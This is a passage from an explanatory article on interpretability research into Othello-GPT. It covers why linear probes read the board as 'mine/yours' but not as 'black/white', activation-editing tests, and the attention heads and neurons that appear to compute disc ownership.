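| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 33.9 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 35.5 |
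| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 34.7 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 34.4 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 34.5 |

The linear black-and-white probe and the mine-or-yours probe are of the same kind, read the same network, and differ only in their labels. The black-and-white probe, at 75% accuracy, gets 16 of the 64 squares wrong on an average board, while the mine-or-yours probe, at 99.6%, gets one square wrong in about four boards. Black-and-white accuracy stays flat after stage 1, but mine-or-yours accuracy keeps rising, as one would expect if successive layers were computing the board in that form.

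The stage 0 scores probably aren't comparable across columns. Before the first layer, the residual stream holds only the latest move and its place in the sequence. A probe can use these to do about as well as guessing the most common colour for each square at each move number, which Nanda and colleagues found to be right 61.8% of the time. The two black-and-white probes score close to this at stage 0, but the mine-or-yours probe scores 90.9%, which is far too high when no information about earlier moves is available yet. Hazineh and colleagues measured 90.8% for the same labels after the first layer of their own network, so the mine-or-yours column seems to be one layer ahead of the two columns to its left. If it were shifted down one row, the mine-or-yours probe would still score at least 16 points above the linear black-and-white probe at every layer, and slightly above the nonlinear one.

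The untrained network's baseline is also hard to interpret. Its accuracy of 34% to 37% is lower than the roughly 53% from always answering "empty", and much lower than the 71% to 73% that Li and colleagues got from linear probes on an untrained network.

*How High Is 0.6?* uses a more demanding baseline, the accuracy a classifier could reach if it had information about which player placed each disc but never worked out any flips. This baseline is about 80% for black-and-white labels and 81% for mine-or-yours labels. The linear black-and-white probe scores only about 74%, so its accuracy gives no evidence that the network tracks flips in that form. The linear mine-or-yours probe closes 92% of the gap between 81% and a perfect score. Flips are the difficult part of following an Othello game, so this is stronger evidence than the raw accuracy, which includes many squares that are empty or hold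 discs that were never flipped.

A nonlinear black-and-white probe trained in the same work covered only 45% of the distance. That corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, compared with the 98% that Li and colleagues reported for the same network. A nonlinear probe's accuracy seems to depend heavily on how it is built and trained.

### Editing by adding a vector

Nanda and colleagues then moved from case studies to Li and colleagues' test of 1,000 edited boards. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction. This edit, h + αw, needs no repeated corrections.

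The score compares the legal moves on the altered board with an equal number of the network's top predictions. The table shows the average number of errors per board.

| Edit to one square | No edit | Gradient descent with nonlinear probe | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the disc's owner | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

An illegal move in the top predictions normally takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors per board therefore means about one such mistake in every 20 boards.

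These results make it unlikely that the network computes the mine-or-yours board without using it. The error counts alone do not favour either code, since the nonlinear black-and-white method did almost as well. In any single position, turning a black disc white is the same change as switching it between "mine" and "yours". The nonlinear method uses gradient descent to calculate a new adjustment for each position, so it can push in one direction on Black's turns and in the opposite direction on White's. The evidence for the relative code is that the mine-or-yours edit worked by adding the same vector for a square whoever was to move. In a network with a relative code, no fixed vector could make a disc black, because that would require pushing towards "mine" on Black's turns and towards "yours" on White's. This fits the earlier finding that edits based on linear black-and-white probes were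 worse than no edit.

The edits worked well only when Nanda and colleagues applied them at enough layers. The researchers suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or that the network may partly undo the edit. The network's use of the board also seems to vary over a game. From about move 30, the legal moves could often be read at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that the network has some shortcut for crowded boards. Edits to positions after move 30 still cut the errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the board still influences these later predictions, even if it is not their only source.

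### A second network, and smaller ones

Nanda's post and the paper that followed it studied the same trained network, so the mine-or-yours code could have been specific to one training run. Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer network on random games and got nearly the same numbers. Linear probes for black and white were right 74.9% to 75.8% of the time, depending on the layer. Probes for mine and yours were right 90.8% of the time after the first layer, rising to 99.5% after the sixth and staying there.

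Hazineh and colleagues used a different editing test. They took a position with two possible next moves and ran the network on both. Then they edited the activations after the second move so that a linear probe would read the board that the first move produces. If the network relied on that board, its scores for the following move should become more like those it gave after the first move. They did, mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no effect, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there. The researchers suggest that the network has finished using the board by then. High probe accuracy at a layer therefore does not show that later parts of the network use the information.

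They also trained much smaller networks. The smallest had one layer and one attention head, the unit that brings in information from earlier moves. About 95% of the moves it predicted were legal. A linear probe could read the relative board from its single layer about as well as from the first layer of the larger networks, but editing that board did not change the predictions as it should have. In a network with four layers and one head per layer, editing worked much as it did in the eight-layer network.

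Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks contain the relative board without using it to choose moves. In a one-layer network, though, the edits may come too late to detect that use, because the only layer is also the last. Edits at the last layer fail in the eight-layer network too. An edit made after that layer tests only whether the final step, which turns activations into move probabilities, uses the board information. The layer's own MLP could already have used some of it. The small networks do show that the relative code appears early and can be computed in few steps.

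### Networks trained on human games

The results are weaker for the network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, about 500 times the rate for the network trained on random games. The best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong, compared with 1.7% for the random-games network. Nanda also writes that the network trained on good play seems to have a much worse model of the board.

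Cao and colleagues describe later work by Vafa and others that supports the same conclusion. Two different openings can lead to the same board, where the same moves are legal. The network trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one such opening but not after the other. It also produced mostly invalid games when the experimenters replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games, however, treated identical boards alike.

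One explanation is that a network trained on skilled play can do well by learning which moves people tend to choose, without keeping track of the exact board. Another is that the network trained on random games saw almost 180 times as many games. Because the two networks differ in both respects, comparing them can't show which explanation is right. The probe figures for the championship network also all use black-and-white labels, so they don't show how well a linear mine-or-yours probe would do on it. The strong evidence for a relative code in Othello therefore comes from networks trained on random legal play.

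### The relative code as a starting point

By 2025, Othello-GPT researchers were treating mine and yours as the normal labels. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) trains separate probes for "own", "enemy" and "empty" at every layer to track what each layer contributes.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network keeps a second linear copy of the board. A linear probe on the activations after layer 5 was 99.4% accurate. For each square, the experimenters then deleted the two directions that the probe used to tell its three labels apart, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe was 33% accurate, no better than picking one of the three labels at random. It should have found any linear copy along other directions, but the test does not rule out a nonlinear copy.

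Researchers have also studied how the directions for different squares relate to each other. The original method trains 64 separate probes and assumes no connection between them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a network could scatter its directions at random and use extra machinery to track which squares are neighbours. Lee and colleagues kept the relative labels but replaced the separate probes with one that treats the square and the owner as distinct parts of a shared structure.

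Cao and colleagues turned from the state of the board to the rules for legal moves. They divided illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any pieces, and playing a move that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn. Linear probes on the activations after layer 5 could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds. The out-of-turn moves are the most relevant to the relative code, because they would become legal if every "mine" and "yours" on the board were swapped. The study also shows that the network is less accurate than its 0.01% error rate suggests, because that rate counts only its first choice. The total probability it gives to illegal moves grows as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

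The finding also appears in general accounts of language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the board as linearly readable and editable only when the labels are mine and yours. This is true of probes that cover both players' turns, but Nanda's first linear probes read black and white almost perfectly because each covered only one player's turns.

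## Why can a linear probe read "mine" but not "black"?

The mine-or-yours board and the turn together determine the colour of every disc. Othello-GPT's activations contain both, yet a linear probe for black and white reaches only about 75% accuracy. It fails because colour is the product of turn and ownership, and a linear probe can add quantities but not multiply them.

### Four cases that no weighted sum can separate

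Suppose a network encodes the side to move, s, along one direction in its activations and the ownership of a disc, r, along another. There are four possible combinations of s and r.

| Side to move (s) | Owner (r) | Colour (c = s × r) |
|---|---|---|
| Black, +1 | mine, +1 | black, +1 |
| Black, +1 | yours, -1 | white, -1 |
| White, -1 | mine, +1 | white, -1 |
| White, -1 | yours, -1 | black, +1 |

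A linear probe for colour computes a score of the form

a × s + b × r + d

with fixed weights a, b and d. The score should be high for black discs and low for white ones. In the two black rows it comes to a + b + d and -a - b + d, which average d. In the two white rows it comes to a - b + d and -a + b + d, which also average d. So whatever the weights are, black discs score no higher on average than white ones. If the four cases are equally common, training pushes a and b to zero, and the probe gives each colour a probability of one half. *6 deep feedforward networks*, a set of notes on a deep learning textbook, gives the same result for exclusive-or: the best linear fit outputs 1/2 for every input.

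The probe's probabilities are at chance, but a rule can still get more than half the answers right. A hand-made rule that answers "black" only if s + r is greater than 1 gets three of the four cases right. Probe training doesn't arrive at such a rule because it penalises the probe more heavily the less probability it gives to the correct label, rather than counting right answers. With these four cases, the penalty for the one mistake always outweighs the gains on the other three.

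The result also depends on the turns being balanced. If it were Black's turn in 80% of positions, a probe that treated "mine" as "black" would be right 80% of the time. If it were always Black's turn, the probe would always be right, which is why Nanda's separate probes for each player's turns worked. Adding the ownership of other squares to the sum doesn't help, because the same board gives the opposite ownership for every piece when it is the other player's turn. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda calls this a pathological example for linear probes.

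The derivation assumes that the turn has its own direction, and there is evidence for that. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained a new copy of the network on 5 million random games, then trained linear probes to read whose turn it was. The probes were more than 99% accurate, and the directions for "black to play" and "white to play" were almost exact opposites. Adding one of these directions to the residual stream after layer 1 changed the encoded turn without changing the board probe's reading at that layer. The board reading changed over the following layers, and the network ended up predicting moves for the other player, with a few mistakes.

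### Where the 75% comes from

A probe that cannot read colours can still identify empty squares. A square is empty if nobody has played there, and a disc never leaves the board, so turns and flips don't matter. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step, before that layer's MLP.

The rest is a short calculation. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, give an average length of 60.0 moves for the random games, 99.1% of which run to the full length. The network reads at most 59 moves, and after move t there are 4 + t discs on the board. Averaged over moves 1 to 59, that makes 34 discs, so 53.1% of the squares are occupied and 46.9% are empty. A probe that gets every empty square right and guesses the colour of every disc by tossing a coin would score

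46.9% + ½ × 53.1% = 73.4%

Nanda and colleagues' linear black-and-white probes scored between 74.4% and 75.0% at every stage after the first. A probe that identified every empty square correctly could reach 75.0% by getting the colour right on only about 53% of the discs.

The small advantage over a coin toss may come from knowing whose turn it is. Each move adds a disc and flips at least one of the opponent's, so the colour that has just moved tends to have more discs. After Black's first move, for example, there are four black discs and one white, and it is White's turn. The table's "yours" rows are therefore slightly more common than its "mine" rows, and a linear probe can use the turn to favour the colour that has just played.

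This calculation explains why the black-and-white probe improves after the first layer and then stops. The first layer supplies the empty squares, and the later layers mainly improve how well the network records who owns each disc, which the probe cannot convert into colours. The calculation also shows why an accuracy of 75% is misleading. Yuan and Søgaard describe the linear black-and-white probes as close to random, which is about right for colour but not for the board as a whole.

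By the same count, always answering "empty", a common baseline, is right about 47% of the time. This figure is sometimes given as 53%, which is the share of occupied squares. *How High Is 0.6?* measured 46% on its own sample of games.

### What a hidden layer adds

A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication. The kind used on Othello-GPT has one hidden layer of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. Write this operation as ReLU. Two units are enough for one square:

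c = ReLU(s + r) + ReLU(-s - r) - 1

If s and r are both +1, the first unit outputs 2, the second outputs 0, and the result is +1, for black. If both are -1, the first unit outputs 0, the second outputs 2, and the result is again +1. If s and r differ, both units output 0 and the result is -1, for white. The formula also works for an empty square, where r is 0. One unit then outputs 1, the other outputs 0, and the result is 0. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of an online university course, describes the general principle that a hidden layer moves the inputs into new coordinates, where a weighted sum can separate classes that it could not separate before.

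So when Li and colleagues read black and white with a nonlinear probe, the probe itself may have computed the colours. Nanda guesses in his post that it did so by combining "I am playing white" with "this square has my colour".

Li and colleagues' check on an untrained network, where a hidden layer hardly helped, does not rule this out. Multiplying two numbers is much easier than replaying a game. An untrained network has no ownership values to multiply, so the probe would fail on it either way.

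The scores in *How High Is 0.6?* fit Nanda's guess. For black and white, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy from 74.5% to 89.2%. For mine and yours, it barely changed accuracy, which was 98.6% for the linear probe and 98.5% for the nonlinear one. We would expect this if the hidden layer mainly does the multiplication. It isn't proof, because nobody in these studies examined what a nonlinear probe's hidden units computed.

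### Does a readable label reveal the network's own code?

The arithmetic works equally well with ownership and colour swapped. If a network stored colour and turn along separate directions, ownership would be their product, r = s × c, and a linear probe would read "black" but not "mine". A network could also store the product along a third direction, and then both probes would succeed, as they do on some chess networks. The Othello result therefore shows that the network stores ownership linearly and does not also store colour linearly, which could not be deduced from the formula alone.

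The probe's results could still mislead in several ways. The probe may score well because its labels are easy to guess from the moves. The network may hold another copy of the board that the probe has missed. It may also hold the information without using it, a possibility the editing experiments tested. *How High Is 0.6?*, published in October 2026, addresses the first problem.

The study calls its baseline, the accuracy a classifier can reach without working out any flips, the *floor*. The *ceiling* is 100%, because the moves completely determine an Othello board. The share of the gap that a probe covers is

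(probe - floor) / (ceiling - floor)

The floor's classifier received the move number, the square's position, details of the last few moves, and who had placed the disc on each square and how long ago. The probes read Othello-GPT's activations at eight random positions in each of 1,000 random games. The last two columns show how much of the gap each probe covered.

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Share, linear | Share, nonlinear |
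|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% | -0.30 | 0.45 |
| Mine, yours, empty | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The share is negative where the probe scored below the floor. On occupied squares, the floor's classifier labelled about 64% correctly as black or white, because many discs still have the colour of the player who placed them. Judging by its overall score, the linear black-and-white probe was right on only a little over half of these squares.

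The -0.30 is harsher than necessary because it compares a linear probe with the best classifier of any kind. Against the linear floor of 76.2%, the share is -0.07. The linear floor is lower for black and white than for mine and yours (80.3%), while the nonlinear floors are almost equal. The same product is probably the reason, since the classifier's input recorded who placed each disc relative to the player now to move, and a linear classifier had no good way to convert that into a colour.

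Another test in the study measured how much the network's activations helped a linear probe that already had the facts about who placed each disc. For black and white, accuracy went from 76.8% to 76.7%, so the activations added nothing. For mine and yours, it rose from 80.8% to 98.9%. Since the extra information needed is mostly about flips, this is strong evidence that the network computes which discs have been flipped and stores the result as mine or yours.

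The black-and-white shares depend a good deal on the choice of floor. If the floor uses only the move number and the square's position, the floor falls to 62%, and the nonlinear black-and-white probe covers 72% of the gap instead of 45%. The linear mine-or-yours probe's share rises only from 92% to 96%. A classifier that roughly estimated the flips would raise the floor and lower all the shares. The probes also had only about 4,700 training positions per square, far fewer than in the original work, so better-trained probes would probably score higher. The small training set matters most for the nonlinear black-and-white probe, which has to learn the multiplication from those examples.

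### Is there a second copy of the board?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports a deletion test that removed the two directions each square's probe relied on. Removing two is enough because a three-way probe picks the largest of three sums, which depends only on the differences between them. A new probe trained on the same 50,000 games was then only 33% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the original, and the paper concludes that the board representation is unique.

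The drop to 33% seems too large. Always answering "empty" would be right about 46% of the time, and a classifier given only the move number and the square's position reaches about 62%. Removing two of 512 dimensions should not have removed the move number, so the new probe should have scored well above 33% even if the network had no second copy of the board. The experimenters may have averaged accuracy over the three labels instead of over all squares, in which case always answering "empty" would also score 33%. Or the new probe may not have trained properly, in which case the test can't show whether a second copy exists.

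The deletion test used only relative labels, so it tested only for a second mine-or-yours board. The evidence against a linear black-and-white board is that the black-and-white probes failed. To show that there is a nonlinear black-and-white board, a nonlinear probe would have to read the colours even after the linear ownership directions are removed. Otherwise, the probe could be computing the colours from ownership and whose turn it is.

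### Separating the square from the owner

An ordinary linear probe has 192 directions, and nothing in it links the direction for "mine on C4" to the one for "mine on D4". Lee and colleagues tested whether the two have anything in common, using a method based on *tensor products*, which combine two vectors by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other.

Their probe learns a list of numbers u for each of the 64 squares and a shorter list v for each of the three labels: current player, opponent and empty. It also learns a fixed linear map that turns the network's activations into a grid of numbers, B. The score for a given label on a given square is

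score = uᵀ B v

This means multiplying each number in the grid, B, by the matching numbers from the square's list and the label's list, and adding up the results. The lists u and v are the same for every board position, while B changes with the game. Every square therefore has to use the same three label lists.

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reached 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 weights, while the ordinary linear probe has 98,304. When Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probe to about the same size using a standard method that doesn't distinguish squares from labels, its accuracy fell to 85%. So the probe can be smaller because of the board's particular structure, not just because of general redundancy in the 192 directions.

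After a change of axes, one of the two numbers in a label's list separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. This fits the notation used here, where r is 0 for an empty square and +1 or -1 for a disc. It also suggests that ownership means much the same thing on every square, instead of being 64 separate facts that happen to be readable in the same way.

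The lists for the squares reflect the layout of the board, though the network never received it. For each square, Lee and colleagues looked for the squares with the most similar lists, and about 60% of these were its actual neighbours. They also tested two controls, a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen labels and a probe trained on artificial activations built from real boards. The distances between rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between squares for the real network, 24% for the artificial activations and 3% for the randomly labelled boards. Neighbouring squares tend to be alike in Othello positions, which accounts for some of the pattern but less than half of it.

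For any one square and label, u and v are fixed, so the score is still a weighted sum of the activations. The formula multiplies several quantities, but it cannot multiply the turn by the owner. An ordinary linear probe can therefore read anything this probe can, so this probe should have the same limit with black-and-white labels.

Lee and colleagues also edited the network by swapping one label's list for another in the grid and converting the change back into activations. The number of wrong move predictions fell almost to zero, about as low as with ordinary linear edits. But they do not claim that the network works with separate lists for squares and owners. A probe with 64 numbers per square can just rearrange the ordinary probe's weights, so its success doesn't show that there is any shared structure. The evidence for shared structure comes from the smaller versions of the probe.

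### General objections to probes

Yuan and Søgaard raise three objections to using probes as evidence that a network has a model of the board. Probes can pick up accidental correlations. They don't show how the network organizes information as a whole. As a result, they find only some of the properties a model of the world should have and miss others, such as spatial relations.

Baldwin's experiments give examples of the first problem. In one, an edit meant to flip the disc on A1 also flipped B2 in the network's representation of the board, and the network wrongly gave a low probability to a legal move on B4. The probe's directions for the two squares overlapped, either because the network's own directions overlap or because the probe had learned that one square helps predict the other.

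In another experiment, Baldwin trained a network on games in which the players favoured one corner, choosing the move closest to it 80% of the time. Probes could identify the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy. But probes on the ordinary network, which had not been trained on such games, reached 93%, because discs pile up in the favoured corner and it can be inferred from the board. Editing the corner preference worked only partly, and it disturbed the board representation.

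High accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence, but the mine-or-yours board has also beaten the baseline and passed the editing tests, including those Hazineh and colleagues ran on their own networks. The overlap between squares still matters when editing many squares at once, because small side effects can add up.

Yuan and Søgaard propose an alternative to probes for studying how models arrange information. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The similarity after mapping was often high. Between GPT-2 and Bart, two older language models, it was 93.1% for random games when the researchers supplied matching positions and 91.3% when they did not. They take this as stronger evidence for a shared model of the board than probes can provide.

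This method has its own weaknesses. The models compared had each trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games between 24% and 38% of their top predictions were illegal moves, so they can't all have represented the board accurately. The activations also came from the last layer, where models that predict similar moves might have similar activations even if they represented the board differently in earlier layers. High similarity also wouldn't show whether the models share an absolute or a relative code, because two networks with absolute codes could match each other as well as two with relative codes.

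Probes can also recover information about the whole arrangement. The tensor-product probe recovers spatial relations, which Yuan and Søgaard had given as an example of what probes miss. Baldwin went further by using the linear probe in reverse, calculating activations that the probe would read as a complete board from a different game. Baldwin then replaced the network's entire residual stream with these activations after one layer, and the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the new board. In about 28,000 such tests, the replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6.

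The objection that probes find only some properties is harder to answer, because a probe can find only what its labels describe. The black-and-white labels first used on Othello-GPT are an example. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, with an example from physics. Suppose a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, which is the quantity in Newton's formula. Similarly, a nonlinear black-and-white board and a linear mine-or-yours board can describe the same activations.

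## How does a transformer that sees only moves work out whose disc is whose?

Othello-GPT receives each move as the name of a square, such as D2, and the only clue to who played it is its place in the sequence. The network adds a learned vector for that place to the vector for the square, so its first layer can distinguish a D2 played on move 4 from one played on move 5. As long as nobody passes, this is enough to work out who placed each disc. Working out who owns a disc now is harder, because it may have flipped since. Researchers understand the first step fairly well but only parts of the second.

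### Heads that read one player's moves

Suppose a player is about to make move 21. The opponent made moves 20, 18, 16 and so on, which are an even number of steps back from the latest move. The player made moves 19, 17 and so on, which are an odd number of steps back. The network can therefore sort the moves into "mine" and "yours" using only their distance from the latest move, without working out who is Black.

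Nanda and colleagues found attention heads in Othello-GPT that separate the two players' moves. At each position, an attention head gives every move so far a weight and adds up information from those moves in proportion to their weights. Some heads put their weight on every second move, alternating between the odd and the even moves as the game goes on. Since Black plays the odd moves, these heads follow the moves of whoever is about to play, or of that player's opponent, rather than the moves of one colour.

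Tracking the alternation between mine and yours requires a multiplication, which attention can do. If odd positions have the value +1 and even positions -1, the product of two positions' values is +1 when they are an even number of steps apart and -1 otherwise. An attention head computes its weights by multiplying numbers from the current position by numbers from the earlier one, so it can use this product directly, which a linear probe cannot do.

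Hazineh and colleagues classified all the heads in their eight-layer network. They call a head "mine" if it reads the moves of the player about to move, and "theirs" if it reads the opponent's. The table gives the percentage of heads of each kind, with layers numbered from 1.

| Layer | Mine | Theirs | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
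| 4 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 12.7 |
| 6 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 12.6 |
| 7 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 78.3 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 73.4 |

Hazineh and colleagues also write that the first four layers contain only "mine" and "theirs" heads, which doesn't match their figures for layers 1 and 2. But by both accounts, these heads dominate the layers where the network builds its representation of the board and are much rarer in the last two. The heads in early layers attend to moves from the whole game, while those in later layers attend only to recent ones. "Mine" and "theirs" heads also appear in a network with a single layer.

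This sorting gives a first guess at ownership if a "theirs" head writes "D2 is yours" whenever it reads the move D2, and a "mine" head writes "D2 is mine". The most direct evidence that heads write this sort of information concerns whether a square is occupied. Nanda and colleagues computed what the first layer's heads write when they read a given move, and compared it with the probe's direction for "empty" on the same square. The two were nearly opposite, with an average cosine similarity of -0.86, where -1 would be exactly opposite.

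They also took 4,569 partial games that included the move A4, replaced it with another move, and measured how each first-layer head's output changed. Two of the eight heads read only the mover's moves, so they register A4 only if the mover played it. Three others read only the opponent's moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* finds that the latest move's embedding, the vector for its square, already marks that square as played, so no head is needed for that move.

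This first guess ignores flips. *How High Is 0.6?* estimates that a classifier that ignores flips reaches about 81% accuracy, while Hazineh and colleagues' first-layer probe reached 90.8%. The comparison is across two networks, but it suggests that even the first layer partly accounts for flips.

### One disc through a capture

A short game shows what the network has to correct. Squares are in Nanda's notation, where the letter gives the row and the number gives the column, counted from 0. White starts with discs on D3 and E4, and Black with discs on D4 and E3. Black opens at D2, White replies at C2, Black plays C3, and White plays E2. White's discs on C2 and E2 now trap Black's disc on D2, which turns white. Black then plays F4, which doesn't affect D2.

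| Latest move | Next to play | Colour of D2 | Correct label for D2 | Steps back to the move D2 | Label from who placed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. D2 | White | black | yours | 0 | yours |
| 2. C2 | Black | black | mine | 1 | mine |
| 3. C3 | White | black | yours | 2 | yours |
| 4. E2 | Black | white | yours | 3 | mine |
| 5. F4 | White | white | mine | 4 | yours |

The first guess is right until the capture and wrong afterwards. It stays wrong until another capture turns the disc black again.

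A program that stored the board after each move could get the right labels with a simple sum. Let r be the ownership of a square before a move, +1 for mine, -1 for yours and 0 for empty. Let f be 1 if the move flips the disc there and 0 otherwise, and let p be 1 if the move is on that square and 0 otherwise. The ownership after the move is

r′ = -r - 2f - p

r has a minus sign in front of it because the turn has passed to the other player. When White plays E2, D2 has r = -1 and f = 1, so r′ = 1 - 2 = -1, or "yours". When Black plays F4, f is 0, so r′ = +1, or "mine".

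Othello-GPT does encode something like f. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read which discs the latest move had flipped. Because most squares don't flip on a given move, they report F1, which gives a score of 0 to a probe that never predicts a flip. F1 combines the share of real flips that the probe detects with the share of its predicted flips that are real.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
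|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for flipped discs (%) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

As with the mine-or-yours probe, the score at stage 0 looks too high, so these stages may also be one layer ahead.

They then tested whether the network uses this feature. They picked a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square, which should make the network predict moves as if the disc had not flipped. The average number of errors, judged against that altered board, fell from 1.686 to 0.486. This is a clear effect, but editing ownership directly leaves fewer errors. The result doesn't show that the network uses "flipped" separately from ownership. Every disc that has just flipped belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, so the probe's "flipped" direction may overlap with "yours". Subtracting it could work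 partly by shifting the network's representation of the disc towards "mine".

Cao and colleagues tested more cleanly whether the encoded board responds to captures. For each of their 1,000 moves that flipped exactly one disc, they found another legal move in the same position that left that disc alone. The second move placed and flipped discs only on squares that shared no line with the disc, so it couldn't affect the disc indirectly. They ran the network on both versions of the game, which differed only in the last move, and used a probe to measure how strongly the network encoded the disc as "mine" rather than "yours". Changing the last move shifted the reading by 13.98 logits on average, a factor of more than a million in the odds.

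### Why the network cannot replay the game

The sum above depends on the board from the previous move, which depends on the board from the move before that, back to the start of the game. A program can apply the sum 59 times in a row, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It processes all the moves in a game in parallel, one layer at a time, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. If the board after move 19 is complete only after layer 5, the model can't compute the board after move 20 until layer 6, or the board after move 21 until layer 7. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a full game this way would take about 60 layers.

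When the network draws on its record of earlier boards, those boards are necessarily unfinished. A comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* explains why this rules out a self-contained component for flips. To work out which discs a move flips, the component would need the discs' previous owners as input, and these depend on its own results for earlier moves. Those results are ready only after the layer that needs them has run.

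The short game suggests how unfinished boards could still help. After White's move at E2, the first guess labels E2 "yours", D2 "mine" and C2 "yours". This is the pattern of a capture, so an early layer can mark D2 as flipped and change its label to "yours" without using the rest of the board. One layer later, a head at the position after F4 can attend one step back and retrieve the corrected label. The other player was to move then, so the head has to reverse the label and write "D2 is mine". A head that attends two steps back can copy the label unchanged.

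Nobody has traced this particular game through the network, but some evidence supports the general idea. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites work from 2025 that identified circuits carrying changes of ownership from one position to the next. The idea would also explain why the later heads have a shorter reach, since the most recent boards need the fewest further corrections.

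The layers also seem to correct a single representation of the board instead of each building a new one. Baldwin applied a probe trained after layer 6 to earlier layers without retraining it, and it was about as accurate as the probes trained on those layers. Errors in the early layers therefore come mostly from mistakes in the represented board, not from a different encoding.

### Neurons that apply local rules

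*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study of one neuron, gives the most detailed account of a correction. In the game it examines, the player has just moved at A4. After layer 0, the first layer, the probe gave "mine" and "yours" about equal probability on C4, two squares below. After layer 1, it correctly classified C4 as "yours". Most of the change came from the layer's MLP, and neuron 421 alone supplied about 37% of it. When this neuron is active, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

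About 60% of the neuron's activation came from the signal that A4 had just been played. Multiplying the two shares shows that the rule "A4 was just played, so the discs below it are now yours" accounts for 20% to 25% of the change on C4. Two other neurons, which also push squares in that column towards "yours", supplied another 30%.

The rule is often wrong, since a move at A4 might capture discs along the row or a diagonal instead. In 13 of the 50 games examined, at least one of B4 and C4 did not belong to the opponent after the move. In six of these, one of the squares was empty, and neuron 421 stayed inactive. The case study traced how this works for B4 but not for C4. Three heads in layer 0 carry a signal from the position where B4 was played. If that signal is missing, another neuron becomes active and suppresses neuron 421.

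In the other seven games, both squares were occupied but at least one belonged to the player about to move. The neuron was active anyway and pushed the network's encoding of the squares in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected all seven errors, one by layer 1, four by layer 3 and two by layer 4. The neuron's activity thus depends on whether the squares are occupied, not on who owns them. The network can compute occupancy almost perfectly in its first layer.

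*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* proposes that the network computes the whole board by adding up many rules like this one. As evidence, it reports that the probe's readings for a square often rise and fall over the first five layers before settling, which would happen if imperfect rules partly cancelled each other out. But the paper traces only one ownership rule and leaves open whether the network also has a single compact algorithm.

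The post also gives evidence of how the network uses the finished board to find legal moves. The board has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns making one particular move legal, with an F1 above 0.99. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of the patterns. Deleting those in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the other moves. Deleting those in the last layer raised it by 15%, so the last layer seems to reduce the probability of moves that earlier layers have made more likely.

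One reader of the post objected that a bag of local rules and an algorithm may be the same thing. Fast circuits for adding two numbers also consist of many small logical checks running side by side, and no single part looks like an algorithm for addition. If a short description could generate all of Othello-GPT's rules, they would amount to a parallel algorithm. It is still unknown whether such a description exists.

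*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation through a short series of yes-or-no questions. The questions could be about whether a square was mine, yours or empty, which square had just been played, and which discs had just flipped. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (45%). One example rule, "C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", involves the same diagonal that first led Nanda to the relative code.

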